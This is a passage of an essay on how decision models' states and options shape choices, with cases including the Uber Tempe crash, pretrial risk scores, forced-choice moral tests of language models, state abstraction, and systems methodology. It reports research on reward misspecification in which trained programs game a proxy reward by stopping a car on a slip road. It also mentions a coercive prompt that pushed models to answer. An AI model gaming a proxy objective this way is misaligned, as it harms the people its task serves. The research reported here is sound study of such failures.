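The system never classified her as a pedestrian and never predicted that she would keep walking across the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her, and at 1.2 seconds it determined that this would no longer work. The sensors had recorded her earlier positions, but the system ignored them each time it reclassified her. The hospital robot had a similar problem in its two corridors, because its state left out the one fact about the past that it needed.

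The system's options for braking were also limited. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than a set rate, the system did not brake for one second. This gave it time to check the hazard and gave the operator time to take over, although it didn't alert the operator. It could then brake up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because it had no option to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

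Removing the one-second delay alone would not have prevented the collision. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, braking within the system's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed to between 31 and 35 mph. The earlier prediction errors wasted more time than the delay did.

### Categories, braking limits and the operator

A heavier penalty for hitting people would not have corrected those errors. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the system predicted that the woman would stay out of the car's way, so the expected harm of driving on was zero, whatever penalty the designers had chosen. The case therefore separates the effects of the representation from those of the objective fairly well.

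The system had a class for pedestrians, but it did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it could not keep an object's history when the object's class changed. In a Markov decision process, the first problem would be an error in the transition probabilities, and the second would be information missing from the state.

By the time Uber resumed testing that December, its software could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere, and it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed. When Uber simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and started braking early enough to avoid her. But Uber had also changed how the system combined data from its sensors, so the simulation can't show how much each change contributed.

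Uber already knew that people crossed there. Its operators trained for jaywalkers and reported encountering them, and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The company was relying on the operator to handle what the software couldn't.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before it. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, and named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

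Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The crash therefore required a distracted operator and the absence of a backup, as well as the gaps in Uber's software.

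The braking limits are harder to treat as a problem of representation, because they expressed a judgment about false alarms. Uber said it delayed braking because the system sometimes detected hazards that weren't there, and sudden braking for no reason is dangerous too. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in automated mode, 25 were cases of another vehicle hitting the test car from behind. (The NTSB did not attribute these to needless braking.)

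If *p* is the probability that a hazard is real, *H* is the harm that braking would prevent and *F* is the harm from braking for nothing, the car should brake when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Uber could have put this comparison into the objective, but instead it removed hard braking from the system's available actions for one second, however likely the hazard was to be real. This supports the view that values come first, since somebody weighed *H* against *F* before deciding which actions to allow. But once the limit was in place, the system could not act on any other weighing, even when the danger was obvious.

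The judgment also depended on the operator watching the road. Uber later removed the delay, let the system brake to reduce the severity of a crash, and kept Volvo's emergency braking active. It also put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that detect when the driver looks away. Uber reported that removing the delay did not increase false alarms, but this doesn't show the original worry was mistaken, because the new tests used different software and a top speed of 25 mph instead of 45.

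### Release or detain

Courts sometimes use a *pretrial risk score*, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again before trial. If a judge uses the score only to choose between releasing and detaining the defendant, helping the defendant get to court is not one of the options.

This omission can change the decision even if the judge's values stay the same. Suppose the judge assigns a harm of 4 to a missed hearing and 1 to detention, and considers nothing else. A risk score accurately gives a defendant a 30% chance of missing the hearing if the court releases him without help. Releasing him has an expected harm of 0.30 × 4 = 1.2, so the judge should detain him. Now suppose that text-message reminders would cut that chance by a fifth, to 24%. Releasing him with reminders has an expected harm of 0.24 × 4 = 0.96, which is slightly better than detaining him.

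A reduction of that size is realistic for some minor cases. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) describe two large field studies they ran in New York City. They first redesigned the summons form to make the important information easier to find, which reduced missed court dates by 13%. They then sent text messages to people who had the new form, which reduced missed dates by 21%. Together, the changes led to about 30,000 fewer arrest warrants over three years. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports in its summary *Text Message Reminders Decreased Failure to Appear in Court* that the text-message trial covered 20,000 people who had received a summons.

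J-PAL also reports a field experiment by Emanuel and Ho on less serious cases. Two interventions reduced warrants for missing court by 3 percentage points, or 16%. They also cut the fines and fees people paid by 4 to 5% in cases where missing court led to a sentence in the defendant's absence.

These percentages are reductions in the number of missed dates, so most people who would have missed court still did. Missing court was very common to begin with, and Emanuel and Ho cite a rate of up to 47% for low-level offences in New York.

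The label "failure to appear" covers both people who hide from the court and people who forget the date. Fishbane and colleagues point out that policies of punishing absence assume defendants know about the penalties and take them into account. Clearer information alone got more people to court, so many of those who had been missing court must have been effectively unaware of the date. The penalty couldn't deter them because they didn't realize they were about to incur it.

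In laboratory experiments, Fishbane and colleagues also found that members of the public saw missed court dates as more deliberate than criminal justice professionals did. These beliefs made the public less supportive of policies such as reminders. The omission from the menu may therefore come partly from beliefs about why people miss court, not only from values. Two people who want defendants to turn up and dislike jailing them could still propose different menus if only one of them assumes that absence is deliberate.

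The trials separate the effect of the options from the effect of the objective better than the Tempe crash does, because the researchers changed what people received and measured whether they came to court, while the courts' aims stayed the same. But the trials didn't test how judges would use extra options. The defendants had summonses for minor offences, so in most cases no judge was choosing between release and detention before trial. Reminders may do less for people accused of serious crimes, who may have stronger reasons to stay away. The studies also can't show whether a court without reminders had overlooked them, lacked the money or preferred to punish people.

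### Tests that force a choice

A *language model* is a program that generates text, like the ones behind chatbots. Researchers often study the moral or political views a model expresses by giving it a questionnaire, which limits its possible answers.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined the popular Political Compass Test. It has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In ten of twelve earlier papers that used this test on language models, researchers told the model that it had to choose an answer.

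When Röttger and colleagues removed that instruction, all ten models they tested often failed to pick an answer. Even the most compliant model did so for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 such responses, 95 said that the model couldn't have an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only 6 simply refused. Some models did choose when given more forceful instructions, one of which said that the user would otherwise lose his job and his grandmother would die. The models were from 2023, and current ones may respond differently, but the experiment shows how a test that forces a choice can turn a balanced answer into a political position.

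Later researchers have sometimes removed a middle option deliberately. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models could choose a selfish action, a generous action or a balance of the two. Every model chose the balance every time. Because this showed no differences between the models, the researchers switched to two options, such as keeping all of $100 or donating all of it. They could then rank models by how often they chose the generous option, but the models could no longer give the balanced answer they had all chosen in the pilot.

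Forced choices remain common. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a test in which models must answer a dilemma with only "Action 1" or "Action 2". In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, when a model declined to answer, researchers sent a follow-up message asking it to choose from the available options. They wanted to give models the same questions that people had answered in earlier studies, and allowing new answers would have made the comparison harder. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the Political Compass Test because its experiments required millions of responses and longer answers would have taken too much computing. It also cites evidence that models lean in the same political direction across different questionnaires. These are good reasons to use forced choices when comparing models, but they don't show that a model would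 take the same position if it could answer freely.

### What more options reveal

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), Choi, Yang and colleagues gave people and 15 language models 307 dilemmas, first with two options and then with four. One added option was a compromise. The other changed the problem, for example by bringing in someone the original options had ignored. People and models often preferred the compromise to either original option.

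The models chose the new options more often when the model GPT-5 had written them than when people had. When people had written them, human participants chose one of the two in 60% of cases and the models did so in 41%. When GPT-5 had written them, human participants chose one in 62% of cases and the models in 82%. The two sets used different dilemmas, so the difference may not be due to who wrote the options. The instructions also emphasised resolving the conflict, which may have made compromise more attractive.

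Choi and colleagues then labelled each chosen option with the values it expressed and found that the mix changed. In the dilemmas about advising people, for example, the share for "freedom" fell by 7.1 percentage points in GPT-5's choices and by 0.8 points in people's. This doesn't mean that anyone's values changed, because the short menu may only have left out a first choice, just as the dispatcher couldn't show what she thought of volunteers when her menu lacked Plan D.

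Adding an option doesn't always make much difference. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked people and models which patient should receive a kidney and let them choose a coin flip instead. People chose the coin flip much more often than the models, which nearly always picked a patient. Forcing a choice would therefore have misrepresented the models less than the people. Because the coin flip was available, the models' habit of picking a side in that test came from the models and not from a missing option.

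### Changing the wording

Röttger and colleagues also removed the answer options, asking two of the models they tested to write a blog post or opinion piece that took a clear position on each statement. One model switched from usually agreeing in the multiple-choice test to disagreeing in free text on 19 of the 62 statements, and the other did so on 23. Neither model switched in the opposite direction on any statement. Both formats asked the models to take a side, so forcing them to choose can't alone explain the difference.

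This comparison uses the same trained model in both tests, so training can't have changed its objective between them. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of the answer options, because writing a blog post is a different task from filling in a form, and small changes in wording also affected the answers. In the multiple-choice test, one model agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Free-form answers were somewhat more consistent across wordings, but each model still gave contradictory answers on at least ten statements.

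Whether an option counts as an action or an inaction can also depend on how someone describes the starting point. A government can allow a practice by legalising it or by leaving an existing law in place. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared how models and people responded to such differences in moral dilemmas. The models usually favoured inaction, and more strongly than people did.

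In a study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues also tested changes in wording that left the physical action the same. "Should the hospital keep funding this treatment?" and "Should it stop?" concern the same two possibilities, so a consistent person who answers yes to one should answer no to the other. Most of the models, though not GPT-4o, tended to answer no whichever way the question was put, while people didn't show this bias.

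These two effects need different treatment. Many moral theories hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so a model that distinguishes action from inaction may be responding to a difference that matters. Broome's test for splitting outcomes could allow this distinction. By contrast, changing one's mind because the wording changes from "keep" to "stop" is hard to justify.

404 Media, a technology news site, reports that Cheung and colleagues suspect the bias towards "no" came from *fine-tuning*, the later training that companies use to make a model behave as they and its users want. If they are right, what looks like an effect of representation came partly from the company's training objective. Holding the trained model fixed can't separate the effect of the representation from that of the objective.

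Oh and Demberg (2025) also found, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, that models gave different answers when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tried to separate these effects using 1.35 million responses from ten recent models to 20 moral dilemmas. He varied whether a question asked the model to approve or oppose an action, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as "A" and "B". Each effect could range from −1 to 1. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the total effect was −0.91, of which −0.70 was a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 was a bias towards whichever answer came last.

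GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased on the usual check, which only reverses the question. But when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", it showed a bias of 0.42 towards affirming the proposition in the question, whatever it was. A researcher using only the usual check would have ranked it among the most reliable models.

Huang also found evidence that the models had fairly stable positions despite these effects. He asked them to rate actions on a scale and, separately, to state a decision in their own words. Two other models then classified the free-text decisions. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of cases, and the decisions closely matched the ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87. The wording mattered most when a model rated the two actions almost equally, and a model that strongly favoured one action usually gave the same verdict in every format.

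The answer format therefore shifts close decisions, much as the modest and intermediate versions of the claim would predict, but it doesn't wholly determine the model's position. The evidence covers only 20 well-known dilemmas, some of which the models may have seen in training. It also concerns only the categories in the questions, not those a model forms during training.

### When finer actions make things worse

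Adding detail and options can also make results worse, as Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained programs on a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for what the designers wanted, then measured their performance on the *true reward*.

In one simulation, a program controlled some of the cars on a road. The true reward favoured short journeys and gentle acceleration, but one proxy reward used average speed in place of journey time. When a small program controlled a car joining a highway, it learned to merge, while larger programs learned to stop the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it left the people in the stopped car stuck.

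Pan and colleagues separately tested the effect of the set of available actions. Each action was a number giving the car's acceleration, which they rounded to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. With a step of 1, a choice of 0.6 would become 1, while with a step of 0.5 it would become 0.5. Smaller steps therefore gave the program more actions to choose from. They kept the proxy reward function and the size of the program the same. As the steps became smaller, the program's proxy reward stayed roughly constant, but its true reward fell.

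Of the cases here, this one comes closest to changing the representation while holding the objective fixed. The result is a little surprising, because if smaller steps keep all the old actions and add new ones, the best possible policy can't score lower on the proxy than before. But policies with the same proxy score can have very different true scores, and training found a different policy when the steps were smaller.

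The experiment doesn't show that finer actions are inherently harmful. Pan and colleagues trained every program on a proxy, and finer actions might have improved the results if they had trained on the true reward. Changing the number of actions can also affect how easily a program learns, and this test covered only one kind of simulation. When an objective is badly chosen, a coarser set of actions may sometimes protect people by leaving out actions that would serve the objective while harming them.

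More detailed information had a similar but smaller effect in a simulated epidemic. A program set the strictness of social distancing rules using a proxy that counted infections and the severity of the rules but ignored the political cost. Pan and colleagues increased the rate of random testing, which gave the program more accurate information about who was infected. Its proxy score showed no clear change, but its true score, which included that cost, fell slightly.

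## Can a simplified model be neutral between values?

Decision theorists and reinforcement-learning researchers have both worked out when a simplified model leads to the same choices as a detailed one, and in both fields the answer depends on what the agent values. A simplification that drops only irrelevant details under one set of values may therefore drop important ones under another. No designer can avoid this by keeping every detail, and adding more detail doesn't always help. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, finer actions made the results worse.

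### Savage's small worlds

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, calls a simplified decision problem a *small world* and the full problem, with every distinction included, the *grand world*. In his example, Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. The obvious model has three outcomes and no uncertainty. But the convertible is a good buy only if Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and either car would be a mistake if illness in the family left him short of cash. So the small-world outcome "convertible" is a gamble in the grand world. Savage thought that the outcomes in everyday models were typically gambles of this kind.

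Each small-world state is a set of grand-world states, and each small-world outcome is a grand-world action. The utility of the outcome is the expected utility of that action.

For example, suppose Jones thinks a sunny summer and a rainy one are equally likely. A convertible is worth 30 to him in a sunny summer and 10 in a rainy one, and having no car is worth 0 either way. A garage lets him choose one of two free tickets. The first wins the convertible if the summer is sunny, and the second wins it if the summer is rainy. The first is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15 to him and the second 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he takes the first.

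Suppose an economist describes Jones's choice with only two outcomes, "convertible" and "no car". The utility of "convertible" is its average, 20, so the two tickets have their correct values, 15 and 5, only if the probability of sun is three-quarters. The economist could test this, and would find Jones indifferent between the sunny ticket and a ticket in an ordinary draw with a three-in-four chance of winning the car. She would conclude that he expects a sunny summer. In fact he has no idea what the weather will do and likes driving with the roof down, so the small world represents one of his values as a belief.

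Savage gives the general formula. If *h* is the better outcome and *g* the worse one, the small-world probability of an event *B* is

*Q*(*B*) = *P*(*B*) × E(*h* − *g* | *B*) / E(*h* − *g*)

Here *P* is the grand-world probability, and E(*h* − *g* | *B*) is the average advantage of the better outcome when *B* happens. For Jones, the model's probability of sun is 0.5 × 30 / 20 = 0.75. If the economist splits "convertible" into "convertible in a sunny summer" and "convertible in a rainy summer", the probability of sun goes back to 0.5, and the utility of 20 is replaced by 30 for the sunny summer and 10 for the rainy one. Refining the model changes its probabilities and utilities, even though Jones hasn't changed.

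### The microcosm condition

Savage calls a small world a *microcosm* if its probabilities and utilities both agree with those of the grand world. He found, to his surprise, that the utilities always agree as long as choices in the small world obey his axioms. The probabilities agree only if

E(*f* − *f*′ | *B*) = E(*f* − *f*′)

for every pair of outcomes *f* and *f*′ and every small-world event *B* that has some chance of happening. In words, learning which small-world state holds must not change how much better one outcome is than another. Jones's model fails, because the convertible's advantage over having no car is 20 on average but 30 in a sunny summer. An ordinary lottery seems safe, since the numbers drawn rarely affect anyone's life except through the prizes.

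Whether the condition holds depends on what the agent wants. A neighbour who needs a car only to get to work might value the convertible at 20 in any weather. The two-outcome model would then describe her beliefs correctly, even though it is misleading for Jones.

Adding cash prizes would expose the problem. If an extra $100 is worth the same to Jones in any weather, he won't mind whether he wins it in a sunny summer or a rainy one, but if the prize is a convertible, he will still prefer to win it in a sunny one. This violates one of Savage's axioms, which says the prize must not affect which event a person would rather bet on. Savage took some comfort from a related result, that a model's probabilities are right if it satisfies the axioms and includes two outcomes that have different values, each fixed across all states. But nobody can tell that an outcome's value is fixed without thinking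 about the grand world, which the simplified model was meant to avoid. He thought people were unlikely to be fooled in practice, but called the lack of a usable test "ground for caution".

Savage also had no rule for choosing a small world. "I am unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds," he wrote, suggesting that the choice may depend on judgment and experience. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) goes further and treats small worlds as things people construct, and an expected-utility analysis as an argument that compares a real decision, convincingly or not, to a game of chance.

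### Attempts to do without the grand world

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, thinks many economists have forgotten that Savage restricted his theory to small worlds. On Binmore's reading, the axioms apply only after a person has imagined everything she might learn, asked herself what she would then believe, and adjusted her answers until they are consistent. She can do this only in a small world. In a large one, she will eventually meet something she never considered and have to revise her list of states.

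Binmore suggests that an agent who adds new events to her model could keep the old probabilities for the old events and give each new event a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is the probability of the largest old event inside it, and the upper limit is the probability of the smallest old event that contains it. Suppose the ambulance dispatcher, whose model has only "on time" and "late", starts to ask about forty-minute waits. Her old model gives a 25% chance of "late" under both Plan B and Plan C, so the chance of a forty-minute wait is between 0 and 25% under each. The true figures are 0 for Plan B and 25% for Plan C, but her old probabilities are consistent with both, so they can't help her choose between the plans.

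Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, object to a different part of Savage's theory. His proof requires every outcome to be available in every state. In his own example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Under this requirement, the cook would have to evaluate a good six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg. Gaifman and Liu proved that, for decisions with finitely many outcomes, only two outcomes of unequal value need to be available in every state. They also proved that one can keep splitting the states of a suitable finite model without changing the original ranking of actions.

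A coarse model therefore isn't wrong just because it is coarse. But the theorem shows only that some refinement agrees with the original ranking, not that Jones would accept that refinement once he thought about the details. The theorem also leaves the list of outcomes unchanged, and Jones's trouble came from an outcome. If "convertible" and "no car" were the two outcomes available in every state, the method would again give a 75% probability of sun.

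Another approach is to assume neutrality from the start. *Expected Utility Theory with "Small Worlds"* (Gyntelberg and Hansen, 2004) gives each group of related decisions its own small world and takes as an axiom that an outcome certain to occur is equally good in all of them. This seems a reasonable demand on a consistent agent, but actual people may not meet it, judging by the experiments in which an aim got more weight once researchers split it into parts.

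### Which states can a designer safely merge?

Reinforcement-learning researchers take the more practical approach of proving which state abstractions still let an agent find the best policy. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Markov decision processes), Walsh, Li and Littman summarise a classification they published in 2006. The table lists its five rules for merging states, from strictest to most permissive. The *value* of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. *Q-learning* is a standard method of estimating those values by trial and error.

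| What merged states must have in common | Is the best plan in the coarse model also best in the detailed one? | Does Q-learning lead to the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward for each action and its chances of leading to each coarse state | Yes | Yes |
| The value of each action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes | Yes |
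| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, but the estimates may never settle |
| The best action | Not always | Not always |

Researchers call the strictest rule *bisimulation*, or model-irrelevance, and the most permissive one *policy irrelevance*. Policy irrelevance merges states only if the agent should do the same thing in all of them, but it can still fail because the agent may need to distinguish those states earlier, when it decides where to go. For example, "keep walking" may be the hiker's best action both on a short path to the camp and on a long one. If her model merges the two paths, she has no reason to take the short one at the fork.

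More permissive rules allow smaller models. Walsh and colleagues describe a simple grid world in which each state also includes a colour and a counter. With ten possible values each, these multiply the number of states by 100. The third rule lets the agent ignore the counter, which reduces the factor to 10, and the fourth lets it ignore the colour as well. The last rule also drops one of the agent's two coordinates, and planning then gives a suboptimal policy.

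Every rule in the table, including bisimulation, refers to reward or value, so an abstraction that satisfies one is safe only for a particular objective. Some agents learn models that predict only value, which ties their categories to the objective even more closely. Hanna writes in his *Advanced Topics in Reinforcement Learning* lecture slides that the choice of abstraction depends on what "irrelevant" means.

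### A robot and a sleeping patient

An invented example with four states shows how much this can matter. A hospital robot alternates between outward trips, when it carries medicine, and return trips. It always passes the same patient, who is equally likely to be asleep or awake on each trip, whatever the robot did before. The robot can go fast, which is noisy, or slowly. Its first reward function counts only speed:

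| State | Reward for going fast | Reward for going slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Outward, patient awake | 3 | 2 |
| Outward, patient asleep | 3 | 2 |
| Return, patient awake | 1 | 0 |
| Return, patient asleep | 1 | 0 |

The designer merges "awake" with "asleep", leaving only "outward" and "return". This satisfies even the strictest rule, because the merged states have the same rewards and lead to the same coarse state. The best policy is always to go fast, which earns an average of 2 per trip in both models.

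Then the hospital starts subtracting 4 for each fast trip past a sleeping patient. With all four states, the robot can go slowly when the patient is asleep and fast otherwise, earning an average of (3 + 2 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 1.5 per trip. With two states, its choice of speed can't depend on whether the patient is asleep. Going fast now earns an average of 3 − 2 = 1 on outward trips and 1 − 2 = −1 on return trips, so the robot always goes slowly and earns an average of 1. Merging the states didn't reduce the reward before the penalty was introduced, but now it reduces it by a third.

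A smaller penalty causes a different failure. If the hospital subtracts only 1.5, the robot with two states goes fast on every trip and disturbs the patient half the time, while the robot with four states still slows down for a sleeping patient. No penalty can make the robot with two states slow down only when the patient is asleep.

### Leaving the reward out

If changing the reward is what makes a merger unsafe, a designer might try to group states by their transitions alone, meaning the chances of moving from each state to the others. The obvious rule is bisimulation without the condition about rewards. But this rule allows the designer to merge all the states into one, because every action is then certain to lead to that state. *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) uses this one-state model as its trivial example of an abstraction that restricts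 an agent's ability to represent good policies. Something other than the transitions has to keep some states apart, and in bisimulation the rewards do this.

A stricter rule would merge two states only if every action has the same chances of leading to each *detailed* state. This rule doesn't depend on rewards, and it doesn't usually merge everything. But in the hospital it merges "awake" with "asleep", because whether the patient is asleep on one trip doesn't affect later trips. The rule drops any distinction that has no further consequences in the model. Someone who thinks that waking a patient is bad in itself would have good reason to call this biased.

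Only a model that keeps every distinction that could affect a choice is safe for all reward functions. For any two states the agent might be in, and any two actions *a* and *b* available in both, there is a reward function that gives 1 for *a* in the first state and for *b* in the second, and 0 for everything else. An agent that distinguishes the states can collect the reward in either, but an agent that chooses only on the basis of a merged state can't. Complete neutrality therefore rules out nearly all simplification, so the model must keep about as many states as before.

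Even with a single reward function, exact rules may not help much. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that such rules can't merge anything when no two situations are exactly alike. They therefore study approximate abstraction, which merges similar states. How similar the states must be depends on how much reward the designer is willing to lose.

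Walsh and colleagues offer a compromise for a designer who expects the robot to face several tasks. Their algorithm solves a sample of tasks, works out which features matter in each, and keeps them all. If the sample is large enough, the guarantees in the table carry over to new tasks. The algorithm may drop a feature the agent needs if the sample is small or the new task is unusual. A simplified model can therefore be neutral between the objectives on a list. The patient's sleep would stay in the robot's model if just one sample task penalised noise, but somebody would have to at least think of noise to include that task.

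### Do values come first?

Critics of the claim would expect that dependence. They think the claim gets the order wrong, because people draw the distinctions that serve their purposes. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) turn this idea into a formal theory in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. They argue that people and animals usually have no single correct list of states to work from. For example, someone crossing a busy road needs to notice the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to notice which cars are free.

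Amir and colleagues define an *experience* as a sequence of observations and actions. A goal *g* ranks probability distributions over experiences, and two distributions belong to the same *telic state* if the goal ranks them equally. (The name comes from *telos*, Greek for an end or purpose.) In symbols,

*S*_g = Δ(*H*) / ∼_g

where Δ(*H*) is the set of all distributions over experiences and ∼_g means "equally good for goal *g*". For example, someone who only wants to walk to the park can treat six routes as the same. If she also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass her café become a separate telic state. Amir and colleagues trace the idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group different objects together as cups because they all serve for drinking.

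An agent like this wouldn't have the hospital robot's problem, because a goal that included the patient's sleep would create the distinction it needed. But the theory defines states by the goal, so the match between them is guaranteed and isn't evidence that real agents work this way. Amir and colleagues do make predictions about learning and the brain, though they call the ones about the brain speculative.

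Experiments with people provide better evidence. In *People Construct Simplified Mental Representations to Plan*, a 2022 paper, Mark Ho and colleagues asked people to plan routes through mazes on a screen. Participants reported being more aware of obstacles that mattered to their plans than of other obstacles. According to the paper, people include an obstacle in their mental representation if it improves the plan enough to justify the effort of thinking about it. This supports the critics, since the task determined which details people used. But the researchers had put every obstacle on the screen, so the experiments don't test whether a goal can lead people to discover details that aren't already visible.

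### When each depends on the other

Amir and colleagues call goals and state representations "interdependent", and don't hold that goals always come first. Their theory itself relies on representation, because it takes the possible observations and actions as given, so a goal can rank only the experiences that these allow. If nothing a robot observes depends on whether the patient is asleep, no goal of this kind can rank one case above the other.

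They also suggest that an agent chooses its goals partly by how usable the resulting states would be. At the start of a chess game, checkmate is too far off to guide a player's moves, so it makes sense to aim for control of the centre. If some telic states are too hard to reach, their algorithm revises the agent's goal to include intermediate ones. The representation then changes what the agent pursues, although a critic could fairly reply that the chess player controls the centre only because she wants to win.

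The philosopher Iris Murdoch described a similar dependence in moral life. "I can only choose within the world I can see," she wrote in her essay *The Idea of Perfection*. Her example is a woman who thinks her daughter-in-law is vulgar and childish, but always treats her well. The woman suspects that she herself may be snobbish and jealous, so she makes an effort to look again, and comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and youthful. Her outward behaviour stays the same, so an observer who recorded only her options and choices would miss the change. Murdoch thought that much moral effort goes into seeing people justly before there is anything to decide.

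The example supports both sides. How the woman sees her daughter-in-law affects what she could sincerely choose to do, such as spend time with her for pleasure. But she looked again because she already wanted to be fair, before her view of her daughter-in-law changed.

If values and representations shape each other, a representation can't completely determine an agent's values, so the strongest version of the claim is false. The modest version still holds, because the proof that no objective can rank merged outcomes differently doesn't depend on why someone merged them. How much this matters in practice depends on how easily the representation can change when the values do. The walker who starts to want coffee can redraw her categories at once, and Murdoch's mother-in-law can redraw hers with some effort. The hospital robot can't. Its designers merged "awake" with "asleep" because they cared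 about speed, and the staff, who later cared about noise, couldn't undo that by changing the reward.

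## Who should decide what the model includes?

If the hospital robot's designers had asked the nurses which details to keep, a nurse might have mentioned sleeping patients before the designers merged the states. Researchers in several fields have tried to turn such conversations into a method. They disagree about where the method should start, and they all have trouble saying who should take part.

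### Solving the wrong problem

The decision analyst Howard Raiffa warned that practitioners often solve the wrong problem. He called this an error of the third kind, after the two taught in statistics, which are rejecting a true hypothesis and accepting a false one. Good data and correct arithmetic don't prevent it. Bond and colleagues quote a similar warning from a 1999 paper by Payne and others, that people may work with options or aims that "would not be most critical to them upon reflection".

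Raiffa's phrase suggests that there is a right problem to solve, but Rittel and Webber (1973) doubted this for public policy in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*. They called policy problems *wicked*, meaning that nobody can state them definitively. For example, planners who blame poverty on a weak local economy and planners who blame it on a lack of skills are working on different problems, and each group's description already points to a solution. Rittel and Webber also denied that a society with many competing values has an "undisputable public good" to check the answer against.

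Operational research uses scientific methods and mathematical models to improve how organisations work. In *The futures of OR*, Pidd (2001) describes the version that many mathematics students meet first. The analyst identifies the decision maker, draws a boundary around the decision, lists the possible actions and outcomes, adds a utility function and calculates the best action. Pidd admits that this picture is almost a parody, but he thinks it encourages analysts to aim for "improvement" without asking who will be better off, and to dismiss people who disagree with the result as irrational.

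Russell Ackoff, a pioneer of operational research, attacked the field at a conference in York in 1978. He argued that managers face "messes", tangles of connected problems involving people who want different things. He complained that practitioners picked out and distorted whatever suited their favourite techniques. In *The Future of Operational Research is Past*, Ackoff (1979) blamed academics for much of the damage. In an obituary, the professional society INFORMS (2009) recalled an earlier speech, from 1972, in which he compared the field's meetings to wakes, with eulogies about how "messes were murdered by reducing them to problems". He wanted analysts to plan with the people concerned instead of for them.

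Peter Checkland, a British systems researcher, developed *soft systems methodology* for people who don't agree on what the problem is. They write several short descriptions of the same organisation from different points of view. Each description names the customers (who may be victims), the people who do the work, what the work changes, the assumptions that make it worthwhile, who could shut it down, and the outside limits on it.

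Pidd tried this on the Operational Research Society when he was its president. If the society exists to serve its members, it should count them and find out whether they are satisfied. But if it exists to spread the use of operational research, its customers are organisations everywhere, and a rise in membership is little evidence that it is succeeding.

Ackoff expected operational research to die unless it changed. Looking back, Pidd agrees with him about messes, Ackoff's term for systems of interacting problems, but points out that heavily mathematical work was still useful for important decisions, such as setting prices that vary with demand. Taking the problem as given may work well enough when the people affected already agree on what they want.

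### Twelve questions about a boundary

Werner Ulrich, a social scientist and philosopher, was especially concerned about people who have no part in a plan but have to live with its effects. In the 1980s he developed *critical systems heuristics*, a set of questions for examining *boundary judgments*, which are decisions, often unconscious, about which facts and values count as relevant. In *A Mini-Primer of Boundary Critique*, Ulrich (2005) calls every proposal partial in two senses, because it leaves things out and because it benefits some people more than others.

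*Critical Systems Heuristics* (Ulrich and Reynolds, 2020) presents boundaries, facts and values as the corners of a triangle, since changing one is likely to change the others. In its traffic planning example, someone who learns how burning fuel affects the climate may change her mind about what counts as an improvement, and her model may then need to include people who live nowhere near the road. On this account, a new fact can change both values and representations, and neither always comes first.

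Ulrich, in *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, sorts his twelve questions into four groups. Simplified, they are:

| Group | People | Their concerns | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who benefits? | What is the purpose? | What counts as an improvement? |
| Power | Who makes the decisions? | What do they control? | What is outside their control? |
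| Knowledge | Who counts as an expert? | What counts as relevant knowledge? | What is supposed to guarantee success? |
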